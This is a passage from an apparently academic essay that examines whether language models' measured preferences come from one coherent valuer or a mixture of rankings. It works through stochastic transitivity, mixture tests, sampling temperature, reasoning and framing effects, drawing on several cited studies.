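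Adding noise does not expose them either. If each member k is a Bradley–Terry chooser with scores θₖ, and the group adds up the members' log-odds with weights wₖ, then the group's log-odds for A over B are

Σₖ wₖ (θₖ(A) − θₖ(B)) = Σₖ wₖ θₖ(A) − Σₖ wₖ θₖ(B).

The right-hand side is a difference between two scores, so the group is also a Bradley–Terry chooser and satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. This matters for language models because many parts of a network contribute to the logits, roughly by addition. If conflicting influences in the training text combine in this way, the model's choices will fit one scale no matter how many influences there are.

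Whether Harsanyi's group is one valuer or two is partly a philosophical question. Rovane would count it as one agent if its members were committed to reaching a single view. A person who weighs the price of lunch against its taste also adds up competing considerations, and we still count them as one person. The utilities give only the total, so they cannot show whether it combines one valuer's considerations or several valuers' preferences.

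### What a poor fit shows

Since a perfect fit leaves the question open, one might hope that a bad fit would answer it. But one ranking with unequal noise can also fail strong stochastic transitivity, as the models that Chawla and colleagues tested did. Let X, Y and Z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Thurstone's formula gives

- P(X over Y) = Φ(1 / √0.5) ≈ 0.92
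- P(Y over Z) = Φ(1 / √9.25) ≈ 0.63
- P(X over Z) = Φ(2 / √9.25) ≈ 0.74

The strong condition requires the last rate to be at least 0.92, so it fails by about 0.18. Z's utility varies so much that it sometimes exceeds even X's. Rejecting equal noise therefore does not rule out the model Mazeika and colleagues used, which gives each outcome its own variance.

Their model still cannot make the X–Z rate lower than both of the others, because the noise in comparing X with Z never exceeds the combined noise in the other two comparisons. *Is Complexity the Problem?* calls the corresponding condition moderate stochastic transitivity. In the example, 0.74 is well above 0.63.

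Besides unequal noise, another innocent explanation is that some options are hard to compare. In a snack food experiment that *Is Complexity the Problem?* reanalyses, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, or the participants may have different preferences. If 58 per cent rank KitKat first and fruit last, 39 per cent put fruit first, and the other 3 per cent rank KitKat, fruit, M&M's, their choices can produce roughly these rates even if nobody finds the comparisons hard. The choices in this experiment did come from many people, but we could not have learned that from the three rates alone.

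A true majority cycle is more serious, because no Thurstone model with independent noise can produce one. GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman form such a cycle. But Chawla and colleagues' main statistic averages cycles together with milder shortfalls, so it does not show how common cycles are.

Even a cycle of preferences can come from a single valuer. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave 20 open-weight models gambles that the psychologist Amos Tversky and later researchers had designed to provoke cycles in people. In one set, the chance of winning rises in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00. A person can produce a cycle here by following one rule: take the bigger prize when the chances are close and the better chance when they are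 far apart. This person picks $5.00 over $4.75, $4.75 over $4.50, and so on down the list, but then picks the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one.

Song and colleagues examined 6,000 triples of gambles and found 330 cycles. Of these, 222 ran in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts and 108 ran the other way. The rule probably accounts for some of the cycles, although five of the 20 models cycled mostly in the opposite direction.

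### A limit on every mixture

There is one pattern that no panel of decided rankers can produce, however many members it has. Suppose that 90 per cent of the panel rank X above Y and 90 per cent rank Y above Z. At most 10 per cent are missing from each group, so at least 80 per cent must hold both views. Everyone who holds both views ranks X above Z, so X must beat Z at least 80 per cent of the time. In general,

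P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality for choice rates, and it must hold for every three options in every order. Rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 break it, since the left-hand side is 1.2. But they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because the majority choice in each pair follows the order X, Y, Z. *Is Complexity the Problem?* uses these rates to illustrate a chooser with one ranking who finds X and Z hard to compare.

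The conditions can come apart in both directions:

| Rates for X–Y, Y–Z, X–Z | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity | Left-hand side | Could be a mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.80 | Holds | Holds | 0.53 | Yes |
| 0.92, 0.63, 0.74 | Fails | Holds | 0.81 | Yes |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | Fails | Holds | 1.20 | No |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | Fails | Fails | 0.80 | Yes |

Violating the inequality can count against the many-orderings view, but satisfying it does much less to support that view. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same test to individual people, each of whom chose 15 times between every pair of five items. In that study, the mixture represents one person whose ranking changes from moment to moment.

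With up to five options, a mixture only has to satisfy the triangle inequalities. Larger sets add further conditions, and with seven or more options, even some choosers with a single scale fail them. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives the example of someone who is almost undecided between options one or two places apart but almost certain about options three or more places apart. Their choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no panel of decided rankers could reproduce them.

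### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues ran both kinds of test on five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. In one description a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. The model had to say which of two acts was morally worse. They used six blocks of descriptions, graded by severity, and presented each block in two orders, which made 12 sets of 21 pairs for each model and 60 sets in all.

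To test for a mixture, the researchers listed all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven acts and checked whether any weighting of them reproduced the 21 rates.

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least nine times in ten | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

Passing the first test in 36 sets is far better than chance, since random rates would pass about once in 400 tries. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ranking, six of them firmly. Mixtures did badly for every model, fitting five sets each for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, three for Grok, and none for Gemini or Llama.

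However, swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of failures, in 26 of 30 cases. In one block, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven acts in one order and the second least bad in the other. A model with no moral ranking could behave like this. If a researcher always lists the options in the same sequence, a slight lean towards the first option produces a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing every pair reverses the ranking. Fitting one ranking in one presentation order is therefore weaker evidence of a valuer than the 36 sets suggest.

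### How pooling can create order

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's rates over all 12 sets and repeated the tests. The averaged rates of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. These four models ranked the wrongs in nearly the same order, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's averaged rates fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged rates matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

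Averaging can make rates fit a mixture when they didn't before. Rates that already fit a mixture will still fit one after averaging, because combining two panels gives a larger panel. Averaging can also create or destroy a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the shared moral hierarchy is an artifact of averaging.

That is one possible reading, but averaging can also recover an existing ranking. Suppose a model has a single scale, measured in log-odds, on which X is 0.5 above Y and Y is 0.5 above Z, and that it also favors whichever option comes first by 1.5. A researcher happens to list X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, then reverses all three.

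| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Reversed order | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Within each presentation order, the choices form a cycle and violate the conditions for a mixture. Averaged across orders, they pass every test and give the true ranking. An analyst who saw only that pooling had made the choices coherent could not tell whether that coherence was real or an artifact of pooling.

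Mazeika and colleagues had some evidence that pooling the two presentation orders captured a real pattern, because it improved predictions of unseen answers. Wasson and colleagues' average is harder to defend because it also combines six blocks with different descriptions. The hierarchy on which the models agreed also has a simpler explanation. Human raters judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every block, so the models may have been ranking the severity of these particular acts, not the principles behind them. A fairer test would average the two orders within each block but would not average across blocks.

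### Why mixtures can still predict better

Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures usually fail, whereas Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures usually predict a model's choices at least as well as a single scale does. Each component of Chawla and colleagues' mixtures is a Bradley–Terry chooser, which is equivalent to a panel of decided rankers, and their coin-toss term is equivalent to a ranking and its reverse in equal shares. Any blend of these is one large panel, which must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so a more flexible kind of mixture does not explain the different results.

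The main difference is that Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture could reproduce the rates exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture came closer than a single Bradley–Terry scale. For the earlier rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the closest mixture gives 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, with a total squared error of about 0.013. The best single scale gives roughly 0.76, 0.76 and 0.91, with an error of about 0.135. The mixture's error is about a tenth as large, even though no mixture can produce the original rates.

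Wasson and colleagues' test is also strict. They read the probabilities directly from the models, so they had no sampling error to allow for, and a set failed whether it missed by one percentage point or thirty. Confident models are especially likely to fail. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, each 99 per cent of the time, a mixture requires X to beat Z at least 98 per cent of the time, while weak transitivity requires only 50 per cent.

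Several differences in design could also contribute. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and both presentation orders, which can only help a mixture fit. They also let reasoning models think before answering, whereas Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off. Different lines of thought could lead the same model to different considerations.

The study of gambles by Song and colleagues suggests that such design choices matter a great deal. It has three researchers in common with Wasson and colleagues' study and uses the same method of reading probabilities, but its results are the reverse. At a temperature of 1.0, a mixture fitted about 89 per cent of the sets and a single ranking about 74 per cent. Song and colleagues averaged the two presentation orders, used five options instead of seven, and chose gambles so similar that few rates were far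 from a half. Rates close to a half satisfy the triangle inequality easily, which is also why raising the sampling temperature helps mixtures to fit.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to measure how far each set of rates lies from the nearest mixture and from the nearest single ranking, with the wording and order held fixed. *Is Complexity the Problem?* develops a statistical test of this sort for human data. Until someone applies such a test to language models, the fact that mixtures predict better is good evidence against a single Bradley–Terry scale but weak evidence that a model draws from several rankings.

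### Three questions in one conversation

The noisy chooser and the panel differ in how long a draw lasts, so telling them apart requires several answers that would depend on the same draw. Saravanan and colleagues show how this works with human annotators. If 80 per cent of people always choose poverty over the species and the rest always choose the species, two different people will disagree 32 per cent of the time, but nobody will disagree with themselves when asked again. If instead each person has an 80 per cent chance of choosing poverty every time they are asked, people will disagree with themselves as often as with others.

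Ordinary test-retest figures do not provide this comparison for language models, because each repeat starts a new conversation and the model may draw a new ranking each time. The answers need to come from a single conversation. Asking the same question twice could lead the model to copy its first answer, so it is better to ask three linked questions: X or Y, Y or Z, and X or Z.

Psychologists already use a similar method with people. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* describes "true and error" models, which assume that a person's preferences stay fixed over a short period and that errors are independent. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* explains that these models analyse patterns of choices instead of single choices, which avoids the fallacies that pooled data can cause.

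In the 4:2:1 case, the two hypotheses predict different patterns. If one panel member answers all three questions, the answers can never form a cycle. A chooser whose noise is independent each time produces a cycle with probability

(2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5) = 8/45,

or about 18 per cent.

| Answers amount to | One member answers all three | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ | 38.1% | 35.6% |
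| XZY | 19.0% | 17.8% |
| YXZ | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| YZX | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| ZXY | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| ZYX | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| A cycle | 0% | 17.8% |

Sixteen conversations without a cycle would be enough to make independent noise implausible, since it would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. But the test needs close comparisons, because if every rate is near 0 or 1, cycles will be rare on either hypothesis.

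### Models that agree with themselves

A language model's choices might also lack cycles because the model avoids contradicting its earlier answers. It can see those answers in the conversation, and it learned from text in which speakers mostly stick to what they have just said. Having chosen X over Y and Y over Z, it may choose X over Z only to stay consistent, without having ranked the three beforehand. Similarly, a player of twenty questions can give consistent answers without ever picking an object.

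It is unclear how strong this tendency is. Song and colleagues showed 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new one. The average number of sets that fitted a single ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The models often failed to repeat a choice even when the same pair, in reverse order, had come immediately before. So these models were not very good at staying consistent with their earlier choices. But most of them were small or old by current standards, and a stronger model is more likely to detect a contradiction. The record also listed the option to which the model gave the higher probability, not an answer sampled from its probabilities, so the experiment could not show whether the result of a random draw carries over from one answer to the next.

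Examining the second answer avoids much of the problem. Choosing X over Y doesn't commit anyone to a view about Y and Z, so a wish to avoid contradictions should not affect the second choice. But if one panel member gives both answers, the first is evidence of which member it is. Of the 70 members who rank X above Y, 40 (57 per cent) rank Y above Z, compared with 30 (86 per cent) of the 35 who rank Y above X. With independent noise, the rate is 67 per cent in both cases. About a hundred conversations should be enough to detect a difference that large.

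Researchers would still have to vary the labels and the order of the questions, because a model may repeat the same letter or rank an option lower after rejecting it. A language model generates each answer from the text so far, so a ranking can persist only if something in that text preserves it. The model's earlier answers may themselves fix the ranking. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot narrowing down its role in this way.

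A positive result would show that rankings differ between conversations but stay consistent within each one. This would undermine the assumption that allowed Mazeika and colleagues to combine thousands of conversations into one set of utilities. It would not prove that there are many valuers, since one person whose mood changed from day to day would give the same result. A negative result would not rule out many valuers either, because Harsanyi's group could answer as a noisy Bradley–Terry chooser does.

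### How economists test households

Economists have faced a version of this problem with families, because surveys record what a household buys but not who wanted it. For a long time they treated each household as a single consumer. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori tested this assumption in 1998. If a household maximises one utility function and is compensated for lost buying power, a rise in the price of food must change its demand for clothing by as much as the same rise in the price of clothing changes its demand for food.

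Couples who bargain can break this symmetry, because a change in prices may also change how much say each partner has. But with two people, a single number describes the balance of power, which limits how their choices can depart from symmetry. In Canadian spending data, single people passed the test for one consumer, while couples failed it but passed the weaker test for two people who bargain efficiently.

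This approach can detect Harsanyi's group, provided that the weights move. With fixed weights a couple is indistinguishable from one consumer. The corresponding experiment with a language model would change the context in ways that ought to affect how much influence each ranking has, but not the rankings themselves. If there are two rankings, with choice rates A and B and weights π and 1 − π, then a change in the weight alters the rate for each pair of options i and j by

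change in P(i over j) = (change in π) × (A(i over j) − B(i over j)).

Different contexts should therefore shift all the rates in the same proportions, by larger or smaller amounts. Chawla and colleagues already have some suitable data, because half of their prompts gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. A single chooser's rates could also shift this way by coincidence, but each added pair and context would make that less likely.

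The single people in Browning and Chiappori's data also served as a control group. They passed the test for one consumer, which made the couples' failure informative. Studies of language models can use the human answers from the Moral Machine as a known crowd, but they have no known individual for comparison. One person who answered the same questions many times would be an obvious choice.

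## How sampling temperature changes the statistics

When a researcher asks a language model the same questions many times, they can adjust how random the answers are by setting the sampling temperature, which isn't possible with a person. Some coherence statistics depend heavily on this setting. Others barely change with it, but much of that stability follows from the sampling formula and so isn't evidence of settled preferences.

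### Why picking one token is a random utility model

When a model has to answer "A" or "B" with a single token, its choice rate depends on the gap g between the two logits. At temperature τ, and leaving aside all other tokens, the probability of "A" is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ)).

This is the two-option case of softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling from softmax is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit and picking the higher total:

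U(A) = u(A) + τ·ε(A),
U(B) = u(B) + τ·ε(B).

Here u is the logit, and each ε is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Temperature therefore sets the scale of the noise.

The proof is short for two options. Suppose that ε(A) takes the value x, and write t for exp(−x). "A" wins if ε(B) is below x + g/τ, which for a Gumbel draw has probability exp(−t·exp(−g/τ)). When x varies as a Gumbel draw does, t has the density exp(−t), so averaging over all values gives

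P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t·exp(−g/τ)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ)).

The result is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the logits divided by the temperature. Economists have used this kind of model since the 1970s to study people's choices. They have to infer the utilities, and they treat everything they can't observe about the chooser as noise. With an open-weight language model, a researcher can read the logits directly, and the only noise is what the sampling software adds.

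The equivalence holds for any network that ends in softmax. A model that completes a recipe with "salt" instead of "sugar" maximises random utility in this sense. The proof is about tokens, so it doesn't show that the model values the outcome labelled "A". It also doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking of outcomes, because each pair appears in its own prompt and the network computes new logits for every prompt.

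### How twelve models chose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested whether the logits from separate prompts agree on a ranking. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, answering with one token and no reasoning, at a temperature of 1. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the seven open-weight models and estimated the choice rates of the five proprietary ones from repeated answers. To remove any bias towards one letter, they took half the difference between the gaps in the two presentation orders.

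The portfolio rankings were mostly consistent. Given a preference for portfolio A over B and B over C, eleven models also preferred A to C in 95.7 to 100 per cent of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7 per cent. Every model also favoured a portfolio that offered a higher return at lower risk.

The models did much worse on two other tests. In one, both letters stood for the same portfolio. A score of 1 meant the letters were equally likely, and 0 meant one letter had all the probability. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.836, while Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since either letter leads to the same portfolio.

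The other test added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals. This shouldn't affect the odds between the originals. Softmax guarantees that no other token's logit affects those odds within a single prompt, but adding a third option changes the prompt, and the new logits were often quite different. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These low scores depend partly on the temperature. With the same logits, a comparison that scores 0.122 at a temperature of 1 would score about 0.41 at a temperature of 2. The transitivity scores don't have this problem, because they depend only on which option is more likely to be chosen.

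An option can lead by a very small margin, however. One of the sample questions offers a choice between a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and a return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. The fitted utilities imply that Gemma 4 31B picks the second portfolio more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and that Llama 3.1 8B picks it about 53 per cent of the time. Llama would therefore give the same answer twice only about half the time. Yet Llama scores 0.994 for transitivity and Gemma scores 0.968, so a model can have an orderly ranking that barely affects its choices.

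### The same logits at different temperatures

Suppose that the logits favour X over Y by 1, Y over Z by 1, and X over Z by 2. The ranking is the same at every temperature, but the statistics are not:

| Temperature | X chosen over Y | Same answer when asked again | Three single answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 20.8% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 12.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 2.8% |
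| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling every logit has the same effect as halving the temperature. Mazeika and colleagues find that more capable models produce fewer cycles, but their cycle rate falls as logit gaps grow, even if the ranking stays the same. Using one temperature for every model doesn't remove this effect, because models differ in the size of their gaps. Some of the trend may therefore come from larger gaps, although the portfolio results suggest that many models do have orderly rankings.

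Temperature can't change which option leads in a fixed prompt, so it can't create or remove a failure of weak stochastic transitivity. It also can't change the order of the choice rates, since a larger gap gives a higher rate at any temperature above zero. Strong stochastic transitivity therefore holds at all such temperatures or at none. But the size of a failure does change with temperature. If the gaps are 1 for X over Y, 1 for Y over Z and 0.5 for X over Z, the strong condition fails by 0.06 at a temperature of 2, by 0.11 at 1 and by 0.15 at 0.5. At zero, all three rates are 1 and the failure disappears. The average shortfall that Chawla and colleagues used is therefore hard to compare across temperatures.

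Changing the temperature can also change the result of the test for a mixture of orderings. Suppose the logits form a cycle in which X leads Y, Y leads Z, and Z leads X, each by 1. At a temperature of 1, each leading option wins 73 per cent of the time, and the three rates add up to 2.19. The triangle inequality limits this sum to 2 for any mixture of transitive rankings. At a temperature of 1.5 the sum is 1.98, so such a mixture could produce the choices, even though the network's logits are the same and the majorities still form a cycle.

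These results assume that the software can draw any token. Many services let users discard the least likely tokens before sampling, through a setting called top-p. With a cut-off of 0.9, the software would choose an option with a probability of 0.95 every time. Buchanan and Foster turned this setting off.

### How pooling can reverse a preference

A choice rate usually combines results from several prompts, and temperature can then change which option the model chooses more often. Suppose a researcher uses three wordings, and the logit gaps in favour of X over Y are +3, −1 and −1. The average choice rate for X is 0.52 at a temperature of 2 but 0.41 at 0.5, so the more frequent choice changes from X to Y.

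At high temperatures, a rate's distance from one half is roughly proportional to the gap between the options, so a strong preference under one wording can outweigh weak opposing preferences under two others. At low temperatures, each wording's rate is close to 0 or 1 even when one option leads only slightly, so the average mostly reflects how many wordings favor each option. These are two ways of combining conflicting answers, and it would be a mistake to treat one result as the model's real preference and the other as a distortion.

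Pooling two presentation orders is safer, because a constant pull towards one letter can't reverse the average at any temperature. At temperature zero, though, a pull stronger than the preference produces an exact tie. In the earlier example of cash and a car, if the preference were 1 and the pull 5, the model would choose the cash 50 per cent of the time at temperature zero, 51 per cent at 1 and 54 per cent at 5. Lowering the temperature would hide a preference that enough answers at a higher temperature could reveal.

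### Why stable results are unsurprising

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures, and the mean utilities correlated above 0.99. This confirms that the broad ranking held across these temperatures. But correlation does not depend on scale. If a new temperature only divides every logit gap by the same number, the fitted means will spread out or draw together in proportion, and their correlation will stay close to 1. This would also be true if the models were ranking cities by population.

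*SaGE* (2024), a study of moral consistency, found that changing the temperature barely affected how consistently models answered paraphrased questions. This suggests that the inconsistency came mainly from differences in wording, so lowering the temperature would not remove most of it.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models at temperature zero and at each vendor's recommended temperature. The models answered 225 short scenarios, some of which set obedience against personal autonomy. Changing the temperature did not substantially reorder the models on either of the two value scales. This stable ranking is weak evidence about any one model's preferences, because it only compares models with each other. The options also appeared in a fixed order, and the more secular or autonomy-minded option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that a simple check of the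 wording could classify. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore look secular and autonomy-minded at both temperatures.

A ranking that changed sharply with temperature would need an explanation, such as noisy estimates, pooled prompts or a fault in the sampling. But when a ranking of one-token answers stays the same, we learn very little about whether a valuer produced it, because a fixed habit would pass this test just as a settled preference would.

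### What temperature zero leaves out

At temperature zero, test-retest agreement should be perfect whether the model's top answer leads by 0.01 or by 10 in the logits. Didenko and colleagues ran twenty models at this setting, with at least thirty repeats of each scenario. Typically, about 99.5 per cent of a model's repeated answers agreed. They calculated that the thousands of answers from a typical model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones, roughly one for each scenario.

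Didenko and colleagues also cite Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can turn variation among repeated answers to the same question into variation between questions. If a model's choice rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, their variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, every rate becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. The answers look more decided, but the researcher can no longer tell which choices were close.

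Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a large open-weight model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at this setting. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the calculations. When the company used software that removed this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that Claude's answers can vary at temperature zero.

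A tiny change in the logits should matter most when two options nearly tie. The film preferences in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* fit this explanation. Between 95.9 and 100 per cent of a model's repeated answers matched the majority answer for their pair, and the exceptions were concentrated among films with similar scores.

Stable answers did not guarantee a stable ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed its answer in 400 repeated calls, but its rankings from five runs had the lowest average correlation of any model, at 0.831. The runs compared different selections of films and varied the order of the options, so the rankings could differ even if the model's answer to each prompt was fixed.

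The models' choices also contained cycles, in 3.8 to 12.7 per cent of the triples of films. Since repeated answers hardly varied, most of these cycles must come from how the models respond to particular pairs or presentation orders. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same choices treats these effects as random noise, and it predicted more cycles than occurred (16.1 to 19.9 per cent). When researchers fit a random utility model to answers at temperature zero, the noise term mostly measures how badly a single scale fits the choices, rather than how much the answers vary on repetition.

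### When the model reasons first

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and temperature then affects every token of that reasoning. The probability of choosing A becomes

P(A) = Σ_r P(r) · P(A | r),

where r is a line of reasoning and the sum covers every line that the model might write. Reasoning thus brings the pooling problem inside a single prompt. Changing the temperature changes the weight of each line of reasoning, so it can reverse the model's most common answer.

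Suppose that a model is choosing between a fall in poverty and the discovery of a new species. At a temperature of 1, it first considers lives saved in 40 per cent of samples, scientific knowledge in 30 per cent, and how long the benefit will last in 30 per cent. Starting with lives saved always leads it to choose the fall in poverty, and starting with either of the others always leads it to choose the new species, so it chooses the species 60 per cent of the time. Below a temperature of about 0.42, it chooses the fall in poverty more often. At temperature zero, also called greedy sampling, it always starts with lives saved and always chooses the fall in poverty. Someone who used only greedy sampling would see perfect test-retest agreement on the answer that the model gives less often at a temperature of 1.

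The formula therefore doesn't guarantee stable results for models that reason, so stable results from these models are more informative. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. They let the model write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and compared the results at a temperature of 1 with those at five lower temperatures.

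At temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, the rankings correlated with the original at about 0.99, and countries moved by about a fifth of a place on average. Across all five settings, 8 of 150 statistical tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. Changing the task the model was comparing countries for had a much larger effect. At least for this model and these questions, different lines of reasoning mostly led to the same ranking.

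The ranking drifted most at temperature zero, where the correlation was 0.976 and the average country moved by about half a place. This setting used one greedy run, while the others used twenty runs each. Based on the poverty and species example, we would expect some extra drift from having only one line of reasoning per prompt.

When Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment without reasoning, the share of comparisons in which the model chose the same country in both presentation orders rose from 81.6 to 87.7 per cent. Reasoning seems to have made this model's answers less consistent, perhaps because random word choices had more chances to affect the conclusion. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and wrote fairly short reasoning here, so newer models that reason for much longer could behave differently.

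### Whose randomness is it?

When an answer is one token long, its randomness seems to come from the experimenter's setup rather than from the model. The network finishes computing the logits before the software draws a random number, and the experimenter sets the temperature, which controls how much that number can affect the answer. If we counted this randomness as the model's own indecision, we would have to say that an experimenter can make the model more decisive by lowering the temperature. The gap between the options' logits is more plausibly a fact about the model.

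A researcher can't infer the size of that gap from choices alone without knowing the temperature. Buchanan and Foster point out that choice rates depend only on the ratio of preference strength to temperature. They also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function, with one unit of utility worth 1, 2 or 4 logits, and recovered scales of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. If the second version were sampled at a temperature of 2, it should be about as decisive as the first at a temperature of 1. Both training and sampling therefore affect how firmly a model chooses, and their effects can't be separated using choice rates.

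A temperature of 1 is special because developers first train a network to predict text at that setting, but this doesn't make the randomness a sign that a valuer is hesitating. If 70 per cent of authors would continue a sentence with "tea" and the rest with "coffee", an ideal predictor gives "tea" a probability of 0.7. The spread comes from differences between authors, each of whom may be quite sure. Later training as an assistant changes these probabilities, so they may not match any group of authors, but it doesn't turn them into a measure of one mind's uncertainty.

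The case is less clear when a model reasons before answering. A random draw still selects each word, but the model then reads what it has written and continues from there. A person's decision can also depend on which memory happens to come to mind, and we still count the decision as theirs. If a model is likely to raise either of two considerations, and they lead it to opposite conclusions, the disagreement reflects how it responds to them, even though a random draw determined which one came up. It makes sense to count this spread of conclusions as part of the model's dispositions, whether or not those dispositions amount to a standpoint. Measuring the spread requires sampling many lines of reasoning for each question, at the temperature people use in practice.

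## Whether the ranking holds across contexts and guides action

People usually keep the same values across situations, and those values affect what they do. If a model's ranking of outcomes belongs to a standpoint, the ranking should stay the same when the model is doing another task, and it should affect how the model acts.

### The same choice inside different tasks

Most robustness checks on rankings reword the question or put unrelated text before it. Trhlik and colleagues instead changed the purpose of the choice, giving five models the same pairs of options in five framings: as a bare question, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They named the task in one line at the start, and in another after the options they told the model to reason within that task before answering. The models made over 1.2 million choices in all.

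About half the choices compared 15 countries on six traits. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of framings, making 300 comparisons in total. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of these comparisons. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was about 5 per cent when they varied the temperature and 10 per cent when they reworded the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to framing, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, with 15.

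A model's choices can shift without its values changing. Two of the traits, life expectancy and level of democracy, are largely factual, yet 31 per cent of their comparisons shifted, against 40 per cent for subjective traits such as "vibes". For Claude, the two factual traits were the most sensitive of all. Writing a school essay is no reason to change an estimate of life expectancy in Peru, so some of the effect must have another cause, perhaps which facts the model happens to mention as it reasons. The factual shifts were smaller, however. The gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and the rest moved by 0.4 places on factual traits and 1.9 places on subjective ones.

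The other choices were between 50 outcomes, such as a nuclear war, a gift of money or one death averted in a particular region. Their order stayed broadly the same across framings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Even at that correlation, about one pair in twelve would change places between two framings if the utilities follow a bell curve. Changes in rank were most common among outcomes involving animals, human lives and the fate of the AI itself, and 60.8 per cent of all outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings.

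Exchange rates varied more. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five framings was 2.47 times the smallest. Comparing the extremes of five estimates exaggerates the instability, and the typical shift between two framings was a factor of 1.55. A rate can also double when a utility close to zero changes only slightly. But utilities near zero don't explain all the instability, since the price of a human life in large sums of money still varied by a factor of 1.89.

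This casts doubt on figures like the ten American lives that GPT-4o would supposedly trade for one Japanese life. The logarithmic curves used to calculate that rate turn small differences in utility into large differences in numbers of lives. With a slope of 0.5, a rise of only 0.35 in one country's utilities doubles the rate. A model may well stably prefer saving more lives over fewer without having a stable exchange rate between nationalities.

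### One valuer in several roles

A defender of the single valuer can reply that people also choose differently in different roles. A doctor treats the sickest patient first at work and puts her own child first at home, yet we still consider her one person. On Street's account, an agent's reasons follow from her values together with the facts, including which task she has taken on. A writer who wants to serve her readers might therefore pick one country as an example for a newspaper and another for a Reddit post.

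This reply would excuse any inconsistency unless the role gives a reason for the change. It gains support if only the choices relevant to the role shift, and if roles that call for similar things, such as writing a news article and writing a school essay, shift those choices in similar ways. A unified valuer should also be able to look at both answers together, explain why each suits its task, and stand by them.

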